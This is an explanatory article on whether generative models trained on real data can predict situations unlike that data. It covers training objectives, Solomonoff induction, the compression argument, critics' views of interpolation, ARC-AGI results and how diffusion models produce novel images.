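# Can generative models trained on real-world data predict situations unlike that data?

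## What it means to predict beyond the training data

A generative model is a computer model that learns the patterns in a body of data well enough to produce more data like it. Such models write text, make pictures and video, forecast the weather, estimate the odds of future events and predict what a robot's camera will see after the robot moves. They learn from records of what has happened or what people have written, but many proposed uses involve situations outside those records, such as a storm stronger than any recorded or a policy that no country has tried. Researchers disagree about how far a situation can differ from the training data before the predictions stop being useful.

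### How a generative model learns and predicts

The examples in a training set come from a probability distribution, the training distribution, which nobody can write down. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as a model whose new examples appear to come from that distribution. A lecturer for MIT OpenCourseWare explains that "generative model" can mean an algorithm that generates data or, in an older statistical sense, the joint probability distribution of all the variables in the data. A model in the statistical sense can predict because the joint distribution of x and y determines p(y | x), the probability of each possible y given x.

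A language model is a generative model of text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model so that it gives a higher probability to the token that came next in the training text. A program generates text by drawing a token from those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating.

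A diffusion model, a common design for images and video, learns to remove noise. During training, a fixed procedure gradually adds random noise to a picture until only noise remains, and a neural network learns to reverse the process. To make a new picture, a program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly.

Prediction is arguably the most widespread use of generative models, according to the MIT textbook chapter *Conditional Generative Models*. To predict y from x with a language model, one puts x at the start of the text and the model continues with y. A diffusion model receives x as an extra input at every step of noise removal. The chapter also explains why one would want a distribution over y rather than a single best guess. Suppose a shirt in a black-and-white photograph comes only in teal or pink. A method that minimises squared error will colour it grey, halfway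 between the two, even though no such shirt exists. A generative model can give teal and pink half the probability each.

### What the training objective leaves open

Training tries to make one number small. Write $p(y \mid x)$ for the true probability of y given x, and $q(y \mid x)$ for the model's. The number is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{train}}}\left[\sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\right]$$

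In words: draw an x from the training distribution, measure how far the model's probabilities for y lie from the true ones, and average over many draws. The quantity inside the brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and positive otherwise, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Nobody knows the true p(y | x), but training can do without it. It is enough to penalise the model by −log q(y | x) on each real pair, because the average penalty equals the divergence plus a constant that the model cannot affect. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood. *Rethinking the Diffusion Model from a Langevin Perspective* (2026) derives the training loss of diffusion models from the same principle, by spreading the divergence over all the levels of noise, so the formula covers both kinds of model. (Developers often train language models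 further, with rewards for good answers, which adds a different objective on top.)

The average covers only cases in the support of the training distribution, which is the set of cases it gives nonzero probability. A model's predictions for an x outside the support therefore don't affect the average, so two models can both score a perfect zero and disagree completely about such an x.

Models that agree on their training data can disagree elsewhere. *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024) reports an experiment with networks trained on only the inputs 0 and 1. All of them predicted well at those two points, but their behaviour in between depended on the random seed that started their training. "Outside the support" can therefore mean a gap in the middle of the data as well as the region past its edge. Adding a little random noise to the training inputs, enough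 to spread them into the gap, made the networks' behaviour there much more predictable. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) proves that, with yes-or-no labels, there are training distributions, even ones with infinite support, for which every learning method can fail outside the support, however many examples it receives.

A low average error constrains a model's predictions in rare cases almost as little as in impossible ones. Suppose a model has an average error of 0.01 nats, which is very good, and one kind of case makes up one in 10,000 of the data. Divergence is never negative, so errors elsewhere cannot cancel the error in these cases, but these cases could account for the entire average. Their error could then be 0.01 ÷ 0.0001 = 100 nats. If the true outcome in such a case is certain, the model would have given it a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 in 10⁴⁴. For a case that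 makes up one in 100 of the data, the same average allows an error of only 1 nat, which leaves the true outcome a probability of 37%. These are the largest errors the average allows, and a real model's errors may be far smaller.

### Two rules for a moving ball

For example, a model might be trained on balls rolling at 1 to 4 metres per second to predict how far each one travels. Two rules fit that data: distance = speed × time, and distance = min(speed, 4) × time, which treats any ball faster than 4 metres per second as if it moved at 4.

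| Speed (metres per second) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed × time, after one second | 1 m | 2 m | 3 m | 4 m | 6 m |
| min(speed, 4) × time, after one second | 1 m | 2 m | 3 m | 4 m | 4 m |

A million more balls at speeds from 1 to 4 would not show which rule is correct. Testing the model on held-back data, the usual check, would not either, because those balls also have speeds from 1 to 4. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) proves a limit of this sort on how well such checks can choose between two candidate processes when all the data come from one range. The paper distinguishes its result from the "no free lunch" theorem, which assumes that every possible labelling of the unseen cases is equally likely, so nothing learned carries over to them. Real data are more regular than that, which makes it possible to predict between known points. But this regularity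 is local, and a prediction at speed 6 requires something that holds beyond the observed speeds.

A learning method's inductive bias determines which of the many rules that fit the same data it prefers. *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves guarantees well beyond the training range for holomorphic functions, which are so smooth that their values on any interval determine their values everywhere. Assuming the rule is holomorphic excludes the capped rule, whose graph has a corner at speed 4. But a ball with a speed limiter would obey the capped rule, and the learner cannot tell from the data whether the ball has one.

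### Four ways for a case to be new

A case is off-distribution if the training distribution makes it very rare or impossible. The word covers situations with little in common.

**Recombination** combines parts that each occurred in training. If the model saw red balls at every speed up to 4 but blue ones only up to 2, a blue ball at speed 4 is a recombination. It lies outside the support of the training data, yet most people would trust the prediction because they assume that colour doesn't affect motion. Recombination is harder when the parts affect each other. For example, two medicines can each be safe alone but harmful together. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) proposes a method for predicting unseen combinations of this kind from very restricted data. The method assumes that randomness enters before the unknown function acts on its inputs.

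**Extrapolation** means prediction where some quantity lies outside the range seen in training, like the ball at speed 6. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) says neural networks have trouble with extrapolation because they assume almost nothing about how the data arose, which works well where data are dense but leaves nothing to guide predictions where there are none. Some researchers use the word more broadly, for prediction at any point that is not a weighted average of training points. With hundreds of variables, nearly every new case fits this broader definition, so it does little to distinguish the hard cases.

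Testing a model on data from **a later time** than its training data rules out memorised answers, but the model may still be familiar with the subject. In *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) tested thirteen forecasting methods on data recorded in 2026, after the developers had released the models. The pretrained models improved most over classical methods on counts of visits to Wikipedia pages, with errors 28% below those of the best classical method on the weekly series. Such counts made up most of the training data for one of these models, Google's TimesFM. On exchange rates, no method beat any other, including simple repetition of past values.

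**An intervention** sets a variable from outside, breaking its usual link with its causes. Low barometer readings often precede rain in weather records, but turning the needle by hand does not bring rain. A model can therefore mispredict the effect of an intervention even when the variable's new value is common in the training data. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future*, built 50 simulated scenes in which one collision sets off another, then made 2,832 variants by deleting, moving or resizing an object or changing its mass. A good model should change only the motions that depend on the altered object. The nine video models tested did this poorly. *World Models* (2026), a survey of models that predict how an environment will change, describes it as an open question whether watching video can ever be enough to learn this or whether a model must also act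 and observe the results.

### Plausible and correct

A wrong prediction can easily pass for a good one, because training rewards a model for output that resembles the data, and viewers notice the same resemblance. For example, a video of a fast ball covering 4 metres in a second looks as natural as a video of it covering 6 metres.

In *Dreaming in Distribution*, Peddi, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026) tested video models on 1,487 real video segments of accidents, such as falls and kitchen mistakes. They cut each segment at the moment the accident became unavoidable and had the models continue it. On a subset judged by human reviewers, four models given no warning of an accident produced the event that really followed in 6.8% to 14.0% of cases. The reviewers judged about three times as many continuations physically realistic. Most often, the models returned the scene to routine, so that a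 person about to fall carried on as before. The researchers then had another AI system study the same footage up to the cut and write a warning, which they added to the prompt. One model, Wan-2.7, rose from 14.0% to 62.2%, so it could depict accidents that it had not predicted without the warning. The other three stayed below 20%. The size of Wan-2.7's gain is somewhat uncertain, because an automated judge also ranked it first but credited it with only 13.2%.

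A prediction can differ from the recorded outcome without being an error. For example, a model shown a coin in the air can reasonably predict heads, even if the coin then lands tails. Peddi and colleagues avoid most of this problem by cutting at the point after which the outcome can no longer change. In other cases, the fair test is calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Measuring calibration takes many predictions.

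### The assumption, and why it is hard to test

The ambitious uses assume that if a model's average divergence from the truth is small over x drawn from the training distribution, then its divergence is also small at particular values of x that have little or no probability under that distribution. "The truth" here has to mean what would happen if x occurred, because data in which x never occurs do not define p(y | x).

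*Conditioning Generative Models* (Adam Jermyn, 2022) describes a very strong version of prediction beyond the training data. Jermyn was looking for ways to use language models in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. One proposal is to describe a world that bans machine-learning research in 2000 and publishes a textbook on safe AI some two thousand years later, then ask the model for the book's text. Jermyn acknowledges that a lot depends on whether the model "remains a good model of the world regardless of what we condition on". A companion piece, *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, adds that a perfect model of text predicts what people write, which may differ from what happens, as with a prompt for the last public broadcast before an asteroid strikes. The piece says this difference should matter little in practice. That seems optimistic for the asteroid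 example, since what people have written about such broadcasts is fiction.

Weaker versions limit the claim to some kinds of novelty, or to cases not too far from the data, and experiments can test only these versions. Testing them requires knowing that the test case is off-distribution, which hardly anyone knows for the largest models. Peddi and colleagues say they use the term only for departures from everyday routine, because the companies have not disclosed the training data. Clips of people falling over are easy to find online, so the failures they report may reflect a tendency to predict the most common continuation more than an inability to go beyond the data. Researchers also disagree about what counts as off-distribution. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that some reserve the term for entirely new classes of thing, while others include a new style or setting.

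CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, does well on sketches and paintings partly because its training data includes similar pictures. Many had taken this performance as a sign that it generalised far beyond photographs. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) found at least 16 million drawings and similar pictures in a training set of about 200 million images. When CLIP was trained on photographs alone, its performance on drawings fell markedly. Earlier work had found little drop in performance after removing near-copies of the test images, but millions of other drawings remained in the training data.

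Public training data make it possible to check whether a test resembles what a model was trained on, but the check is still difficult. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the published training data of the language model Olmo 3 for items that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. They found at least one for every question in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76% of those in a harder set from programming contests, though they had sampled only 1% of the data from the main training stage. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates. They sum up the field by writing, "True hold-out has never been tried". *OODBench* (2026), a test for models that read images, estimates that the overlap between its pictures and the training data of open models is 5%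 or less for at least nine in ten of them. For closed models, the overlap can only be inferred.

A model's success on a test is hard to interpret if its training data contain what the test was meant to withhold, a problem called leakage. Experimenters have two main ways to avoid this. They can train a model from scratch on data they chose item by item, which usually means a small model in a simple world, or they can ask a large model about events that occur after its training data end.

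## The view that good prediction requires learning what produced the data

Both kinds of experiment cover only the cases that somebody thought to withhold. For other cases, people rely on arguments about what training tends to produce. The most optimistic argument starts from how hard it is to predict varied data well. Internet text includes shop receipts, whose last line is the sum of the lines above it. A model could store thousands of receipts, but a procedure for addition takes less space and also gives the right total on receipts the model hasn't seen.

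Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, made this argument in a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had suggested that a model trained to predict human text might match people but never surpass them. Sutskever replied that predicting the next token well "means that you understand the underlying reality" behind it. He reasoned that people's writing comes from their thoughts, feelings and ideas, so a model that predicts the writing must learn something about those too. One could then ask the model what "a person with great insight, wisdom, and capability" would do, even if no such person exists. Sutskever expected the model to work out the answer from the data of regular people, "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

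A 2017 OpenAI experiment illustrates Sutskever's point on a small scale. Researchers trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon product reviews. According to a book chapter published by Manning, a single unit in the network came to track whether the review was favourable, because the reviewer's opinion affects which characters come next. But reviewers' opinions influenced the text throughout the training data, so the experiment doesn't show that the network could handle a new kind of text.

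### The same argument for video

OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) extended the argument to video with Sora, a diffusion model that could generate a minute of footage. Objects in Sora's videos often persisted after being hidden from view, and a man eating a burger could leave bite marks in it. OpenAI had not built in any rules about three-dimensional space or objects, and called these abilities "purely phenomena of scale". It concluded that larger video models were a promising path to general-purpose simulators of the physical world. As evidence, OpenAI presented selected clips but did not report how often the physics was right, and it acknowledged that Sora got shattering glass wrong.

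Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) offered much more evidence in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*. "Zero-shot" means that the model gets an instruction but no further training for the task. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, gave Google's Veo 3 a first frame and a written instruction, and analysed 18,384 of the resulting videos. In one task, a red circle had to slide through a maze to a green one without crossing a wall. Veo 3 solved 78% of the 5×5 mazes within ten attempts, while Veo 2, released about half a year earlier, solved 14%. Ten attempts is a generous allowance, since a model with only a 14% chance of success on each independent attempt would also solve about 78% of mazes. A language model rewrites the prompts before Veo receives them, so the language model might have solved the mazes. To check, the researchers gave the maze pictures to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a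 strong language model, which could not reliably solve them.

These results show that one model can do many things nobody trained it to do, but not that it can predict situations unlike its training data, since a huge collection of videos may well include people tracing mazes. Familiar footage may also affect performance. When the researchers asked Veo 3 to pick out the objects in a picture, it scored 0.74 out of 1 when the prompt specified a green background and 0.66 when it specified white, possibly because green screens are common in video. The study's evidence is weakest for the claim about simulation. It measured performance on seven tasks, none of them about physics, and illustrated buoyancy and air resistance only with examples. The collision tests by Li, Xu and colleagues, where video models did poorly, came closer to measuring how well models simulate physics.

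### Prediction as compression

Sutskever gave the argument a mathematical form in an August 2023 talk, transcribed in *On Ilya Sutskever's A Theory of Unsupervised Learning*. This version relies on the fact that every method of prediction is also a method of compressing files, and vice versa.

Suppose a weather station reports sun half the time, cloud a quarter of the time, and rain and snow an eighth of the time each. If it uses the codes 0 for sun, 10 for cloud, 110 for rain and 111 for snow, it sends an average of 1.75 bits per report, compared with 2 bits if all four codes were the same length. No code is the beginning of another, so the receiver can tell where each one ends. Each code's length equals −log₂ p, where p is the probability of that report, and this gives the lowest possible average. A station that chose code lengths using the wrong probabilities would send more bits on average,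 and the excess is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, now in bits instead of nats.

For a sequence of reports, the probabilities multiply and so the lengths add up:

$$-\log_2 q(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\sum_{t=1}^{n}-\log_2 q(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The right-hand side is the language model's training loss, summed over the text. The left-hand side is, to within a couple of bits, the size of the file that a compressor could make with that model. Lowering the loss is therefore the same as shrinking the file. The receiver also needs the model to decode the file, so a fair count adds the length of the model's description.

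With that addition, the shortest description is often one of the process that produced the data. The first million digits of π look random, and a predictor that uses only how often each digit occurs needs log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits per digit, or 3.32 million bits in all. A program that calculates π might take a few thousand bits, and it also produces the next million digits, which were not in the data. Similarly, the two rules for the rolling ball fit the data equally well, but a preference for short descriptions favors speed × time because it takes fewer symbols than min(speed, 4) × time.

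Sutskever used compression to explain why training on one body of data, X, can help with another, Y. A good compressor given both together will use patterns in X to compress Y further, and the number of bits this saves measures how much the two have in common. The ideal compressor would find the shortest program that outputs the data. The length of that program is the data's Kolmogorov complexity. This compressor guarantees what Sutskever called "low regret", meaning that no other method could have got much more help from X. Its errors on Y can still be large because, as Sutskever noted, X may be useless for Y, and then even the ideal compressor gains nothing from it.

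### Solomonoff induction

In the 1960s, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff worked out what prediction would look like if one could consider every possible program. The later account by Solomonoff (2003), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, begins with a universal computer, one that can run any program, whose input is a string of coin flips. The chance that the flips spell out a particular program of L bits is 2⁻ᴸ. The probability that the output starts with a sequence x is then the sum over all the programs that would produce it:

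$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,\text{output of }p\text{ starts with }x}2^{-|p|}$$

The predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), with a small correction so that the probabilities of 0 and 1 sum to one. Programs that contradict the data get zero weight. Among the rest, a program 10 bits longer than another gets 1/1,024 of the other's weight.

Now suppose that some process μ really generates the sequence, that a computer can calculate its probabilities, and that the shortest program for doing so is K bits long. Solomonoff proved that

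$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\bigl(M(1\mid x_{<t})-\mu(1\mid x_{<t})\bigr)^2\;\le\;\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for the bits before position t. The proof is short. The true process is among the programs, with a weight of about 2⁻ᴷ, so M(x) is at least 2⁻ᴷ μ(x) for every x. A compressor based on M therefore never needs more than K bits beyond what a compressor with the true probabilities would need. In nats, the total expected divergence is at most K ln 2, and for a single bit the squared error is at most half the divergence.

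If a 1,000-bit program describes the process, the predictor's total squared error is at most about 347, however long the sequence runs. A forecast of 50% for a bit that is certain adds 0.25, so the predictor can make at most 1,386 forecasts that bad. Over a billion bits, the average squared error is below one in a million. This assumes only that some program describes the world, which *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls a very weak assumption.

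### What the bound leaves out

The bound limits the total error but not when the errors occur. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, analyse a sequence of zeros that switches permanently to ones. If the switch comes after about a million zeros, a program needs roughly 20 bits to specify its position. A program that prints only zeros doesn't need those bits, so the predictor gives it far more weight. When the first 1 arrives, the predictor has given it a probability of around one in a million. This mistake adds at most 1 to the total error, a small part of what the bound allows, but it occurs at the only point where the sequence changes.

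Solomonoff discussed this problem too, using the example of a system that has answered many algebra questions almost perfectly and is then asked one about linguistics. He wrote, "Certainly we would not expect the small errors to continue!" The theorem still holds because the shortest program for a process that can answer both kinds of question is longer, which raises K and the amount of error the theorem allows. A good record in one field therefore doesn't guarantee accurate answers to the first questions in another.

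Hypothetical inputs are a further difficulty because the bound is an average over sequences that the true process generates. Chernov and colleagues note that M can predict very badly after a past that is atypical of the process. Such pasts are so improbable that errors after them barely affect the average. A prompt describing a world without machine-learning research since 2000, as in Jermyn's proposal, is one such past. Solomonoff induction also recovers from its mistakes by observing each real next bit, but a textbook from a hypothetical world has no real next line to observe.

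No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a simple proof, adapted from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that no predictor a computer can run will learn every sequence that Solomonoff induction can. For any such predictor, the proof builds a sequence by always choosing a next bit that the predictor gives a probability of 50% or less. A short addition to the predictor's own program generates this sequence, so Solomonoff induction would eventually learn it, but the predictor never will. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) concludes that computable approximations lose the universal convergence that made the method attractive.

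The length of a program also depends on the computer that runs it. On a machine with a built-in command for capped speeds, the capped rule for the ball could be shorter. More data usually reduces such disagreements, but in an off-distribution case the data that would settle them is missing. Sterkenburg also doubts that the theorem supports a preference for simplicity at all. The proof requires only that the true process has some positive weight, which is true under any scheme that gives every program a positive weight. Short programs deserve more weight only if the world tends to follow short programs. Physics gives some reason to think it does, but that is an assumption about the world, not a result of the theorem.

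### Do neural networks prefer simple rules?

Sutskever connects the ideal compressor to real models by treating a neural network as a small computer and training as a search through the programs it can run. On this account, larger networks come closer to the ideal. But ordinary training doesn't penalize a network for the length of its description, so the preference for short programs would have to come from somewhere else.

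Experiments have found a preference for simple rules in small networks. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, studied networks with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output, which allow 128 input combinations and 2¹²⁸ possible rules. They set a network's weights at random 100 million times, with no training, and found that the probability of getting a given rule fell roughly exponentially with the rule's complexity. They then trained networks on 64 of the combinations and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ rules fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that chose among them at random did no better than chance on the test half. The networks did much better when the true rule was simple. Starting from larger random weights, which weakens the preference for simplicity, networks still fit the training half perfectly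 but made more errors on the test half. On very complex rules, both versions did badly.

Mingard and colleagues varied the networks' preference for simple rules, so their results are good evidence that this preference helps networks generalise. The results are weaker evidence about off-distribution cases, because the test inputs were chosen at random from the same 128 inputs as the training data. The researchers measured complexity with a Lempel–Ziv method, related to the one in zip files, which finds repetition. It would rate the digits of π as highly complex, although a short program generates them. So the results show that the networks preferred rules with repetitive outputs, but not that they preferred short programs in general.

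The preference can also depend on the training method. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues studied how networks can memorise their training examples and then, sometimes much later, suddenly start to get new ones right. Every network's complexity rose during memorisation. In networks trained with regularisation, a pressure towards simpler solutions, complexity fell again as they began to generalise. Without regularisation it stayed high, and the networks never generalised. At least on these small tasks, then, low training loss was not enough for a network to generalise.

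### What follows if the view is right

Sutskever has since become more cautious. In a second interview, which Patel published as *Ilya Sutskever* in November 2025, he said that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and doubted that making them a hundred times larger would transform everything. He compared them to a student who practises for 10,000 hours to win programming contests and then has a less successful career than a talented classmate who practised for 100. His comments are consistent with the compression argument, which concerns the best possible predictor. The argument doesn't establish how close today's models come to that ideal, which only experiments can show.

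The view makes testable predictions. If a model has learned the process that produced its data, distance from the training examples should matter little, and the model should predict a ball moving at 6 metres per second as well as one moving at 3. A model that compares new cases with familiar ones should get worse as that distance grows. The view also implies that separately trained models will agree more about off-distribution cases as their loss falls, because they are all approaching the same process. If the data don't determine the answers in those cases, the answers should instead vary with arbitrary details of training such as the random seed, as they did for the networks trained only on the inputs 0 and 1.

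If this view is right, models should also sometimes produce better work than any in their training data, and AI proofs of open problems in mathematics may be an example. The quantities driving the process that produced the data should be present inside the network, as the reviewer's opinion was in the 2017 experiment. Researchers have looked for such quantities in networks trained on moves from the board game Othello and on the orbits of planets, where they know the true rules and can compare them with what the network learned.

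## The view that models match new cases to familiar ones

A network could also predict well by comparing each new case with similar ones from its training data. If the data are plentiful, a close match nearly always exists and the average error is low, even if nothing in the network corresponds to the process behind the data. Such a network would predict well for a ball moving at 3 metres per second because its training data included balls at 2.9 and 3.1, but it would have few similar cases to compare with a ball at 6. François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, holds a version of this view. So do the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks for images and Meta's former chief AI scientist.

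### Fitting a curve

Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python* (2025) describes a neural network as a big curve fitted to a large dataset. The network treats each input as a point in a space with many dimensions, and each layer moves the points smoothly. Chollet compares this to uncrumpling a ball of paper, where the paper is the data manifold, the lower-dimensional surface on which real data lie. A photograph with a million pixels could vary in a million ways, but nearly all of those variations would look like static. Photographs of a face differ mainly in things like pose and lighting. Once the network has flattened the manifold, it can predict a new point from its neighbours.

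Chollet calls this process interpolation on a manifold and says it produces only "local generalization". A network can handle variations that its training data cover densely, such as new camera angles. Chollet contrasts this with "extreme generalization", the ability to handle never-before-seen situations with little or no new data. A network would need tens of thousands or even millions of trial launches to learn to land a rocket on the moon, while engineers can use physics to work out how to do it and succeed within a few attempts.

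The shape of such a network's output helps to explain why it would do worse further from its data. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) describes a common type of network whose output is made of flat pieces joined at their edges. Beyond the outermost edge, the last piece continues in a straight line. Suppose a network has learned the square of a ball's speed for speeds up to 4, and continues along the slope it has reached there. At speed 6 it gives 32 instead of 36, and at speed 10 it gives 64 instead of 100. For a quantity that does grow in a straight line, such as the distance a ball covers in one second, the same type of network would be right at any speed.

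Chollet gives the example of a trick question, common on the internet, about whether a kilo of steel or a kilo of feathers is heavier. For some months after its release, ChatGPT answered that ten kilos of steel weigh the same as one kilo of feathers. Chollet also says that a network trained on hundreds of thousands of sums never quite learns addition, because smooth transformations are badly suited to exact steps such as carrying a digit. The grokking experiments of DeMoss and colleagues count against a general version of that claim, since their networks eventually got new arithmetic problems right. But those problems used the same small set of numbers as the training examples, so the networks did not have to handle longer sums.

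### Marcus and LeCun

Marcus has made a similar argument since the 1990s. As Freeborn recounts, Marcus trained a small network to output whatever number it received, but showed it only even numbers. It worked on other even numbers nearby and gave nonsensical answers for odd ones. The reason is clearest in binary, which Marcus used in his early work. Every even number ends in 0, so the network could fit all its training data by always making the last digit 0. In a June 2025 essay, *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus wrote that language models still have this weakness and that they generalise within their training distribution but tend to break down outside it.

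Chollet's objection applies to fitted curves in general, but LeCun's is mainly to training networks to generate their output piece by piece. In a March 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, LeCun argued that each new token has some chance of taking the text outside the set of reasonable answers, and that these chances accumulate. If each token has an independent 0.1% chance of doing this and the model can never recover, a 1,000-token answer has only a 37% chance of staying reasonable. But current models often notice and correct their own mistakes, so the assumption that they can never recover is too strong. LeCun also thinks it is a mistake to predict every pixel of a video, because most of the detail is unpredictable. His 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposes world models that predict a more abstract summary of what will happen. He has since founded a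 company, AMI Labs, to build them.

### Puzzles designed to be unfamiliar

Chollet devised the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a system copes with novelty. In the first two versions, each puzzle has its own rule for changing one coloured grid into another, and the solver must infer the rule from a few examples. The textbook prints a puzzle that it says no leading language model can solve, because models are "helpless" when a problem has no direct equivalent in their training data. At the end of 2025 the evidence still seemed to support this. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 1,455 teams in that year's competition scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2. The abstract of Chollet's talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025) begins, "Large-scale pretraining has plateaued on true generalization."

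Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* reports that the winning score a year later was 91.25%. AI systems had also learned to play ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games with no instructions, where the player must work out even the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 the model scored 62.7% with standard software, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, and 99.9% with software that also preserves its reasoning between requests. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. By December, Faisal reports, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 81.2% with the standard software.

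These scores are hard to reconcile with the claim that language models are helpless on unfamiliar problems. They are weaker evidence against a narrower claim in the same book, that networks cannot "on their own" put together new programs for new situations. GPT-6 Astra wrote down the rules of each game in its own shorthand and could compare them with what happened after every move. This is more like working out a theory than fitting a curve to known points. But the method depends on feedback, which is missing when someone asks a model about a world that doesn't exist or a policy nobody has tried.

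The ARC Prize Foundation is now developing ARC-AGI-4, which Faisal says will require inventing new ideas. A defender of Chollet's original view could also reply that the puzzles were closer to the training data than they looked. Judging that reply requires a way to measure how close a new case is to the training data.

### Inside or outside the data

The usual measure in mathematics is the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the training points. With two variables, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Prediction inside the hull is interpolation, and prediction outside it is extrapolation in the broader sense that some researchers use. This definition does not support the critics' view. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argued in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that with more than about 100 variables, a new point almost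 never lies inside the hull.

A point lies outside the hull if there is even one direction in which it is further out than every training point, and each extra variable adds more directions. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. When d is large, a new point will almost certainly be outside the hull unless the number of training points exceeds roughly

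$$\frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

For 100 dimensions, that is about 11 trillion points.

The researchers tested whether the problem disappears once a network has turned raw pixels into more meaningful features. They used a network that describes each picture by 512 numbers, picked 10, 20 or 30 of those numbers at random, and counted how many test pictures fell inside the hull of the training pictures.

| Dataset | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
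|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR (small photographs) | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Networks classify pictures like these very well, so by this definition they extrapolate successfully all the time. Balestriero and colleagues concluded that being inside or outside the hull is a poor indicator of how well a model will do. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted in an appendix that high-dimensional data require extrapolation in this sense even when the test cases come from the training distribution.

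Critics can reply that the hull is the wrong shape to measure against. Suppose the training points lie on a circle. Their hull is a polygon, and any new point on the circle lies outside it, however many training points there are. But a model that has learned the curve can predict the new point from its close neighbours on each side. Freeborn notes that Chollet had proposed this kind of interpolation along the manifold in 2019. Real pictures seem to fit this description. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) found that test photographs lie outside the hull of the training photographs but much closer to it than random data would. *Over-parameterization* (2022) calls the extrapolation in image classification "significant yet limited".

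Freeborn thinks both sides are probably right, since most predictions lie outside the hull but close to the manifold. That seems fair, and it means the 2021 result refutes a common way of stating the critics' view but not the view itself. The manifold version is hard to test, though, because nobody can specify the manifold of all photographs or all text. A critic can say that a strange case must have been on the manifold if the model succeeds, and off it if the model fails. A useful test has to measure how unfamiliar each case is without looking at whether the model got it right.

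### How diffusion models make anything new

Image generators raise the question of familiarity in an especially clear form, because a diffusion model that did its training task perfectly would never produce a new picture. Training scores the network's guess at the original by squared error, so its best answer to a noisy picture is the average of all the originals that could have produced it, weighted by how likely each one is. If the only possible originals are the training pictures $x_1, x_2, \dots$, the best answer for a noisy picture $x$ at noise level $\sigma$ is

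$$D(x,\sigma)=\sum_i w_i\,x_i,\qquad w_i\propto\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. Take two training pictures of a single pixel each, one with brightness 0 and the other with brightness 1, and a noisy pixel of 0.6. When the noise level is 1, the weights are nearly equal and the best guess is about 0.52. When it is 0.1, the second picture gets more than 99.99% of the weight and the guess is almost exactly 1. As the program removes the noise, then, the result settles on one of the two training pictures. The same happens with a million pictures of a million pixels each.

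Diffusion models copy their training pictures when they have few of them. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Guth, Simoncelli and Mallat (2024) trained two models on non-overlapping sets of photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrities' faces, then started both from the same random noise. With small training sets, each model returned a picture from its own set, so the two results showed different people. With about 100,000 pictures each, the models produced nearly the same face, which was in neither training set.

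That result rules out the simplest version of the matching view, in which each model copies its closest training picture. The two models had no training pictures in common, so they could not have agreed by copying. Something about the general pattern of faces, together with the design of the network, must have determined what they produced.

### A mosaic of patches

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, explain the novelty by two restrictions on what many image networks can compute. Such a network cleans up each pixel using only a small patch around it. It also applies the same rule to every patch, wherever the patch is in the picture. Kamb and Ganguli derived the best possible denoiser under both restrictions. It uses the same weighted average as before, but computes it separately for each patch, using patches from anywhere in any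 training picture.

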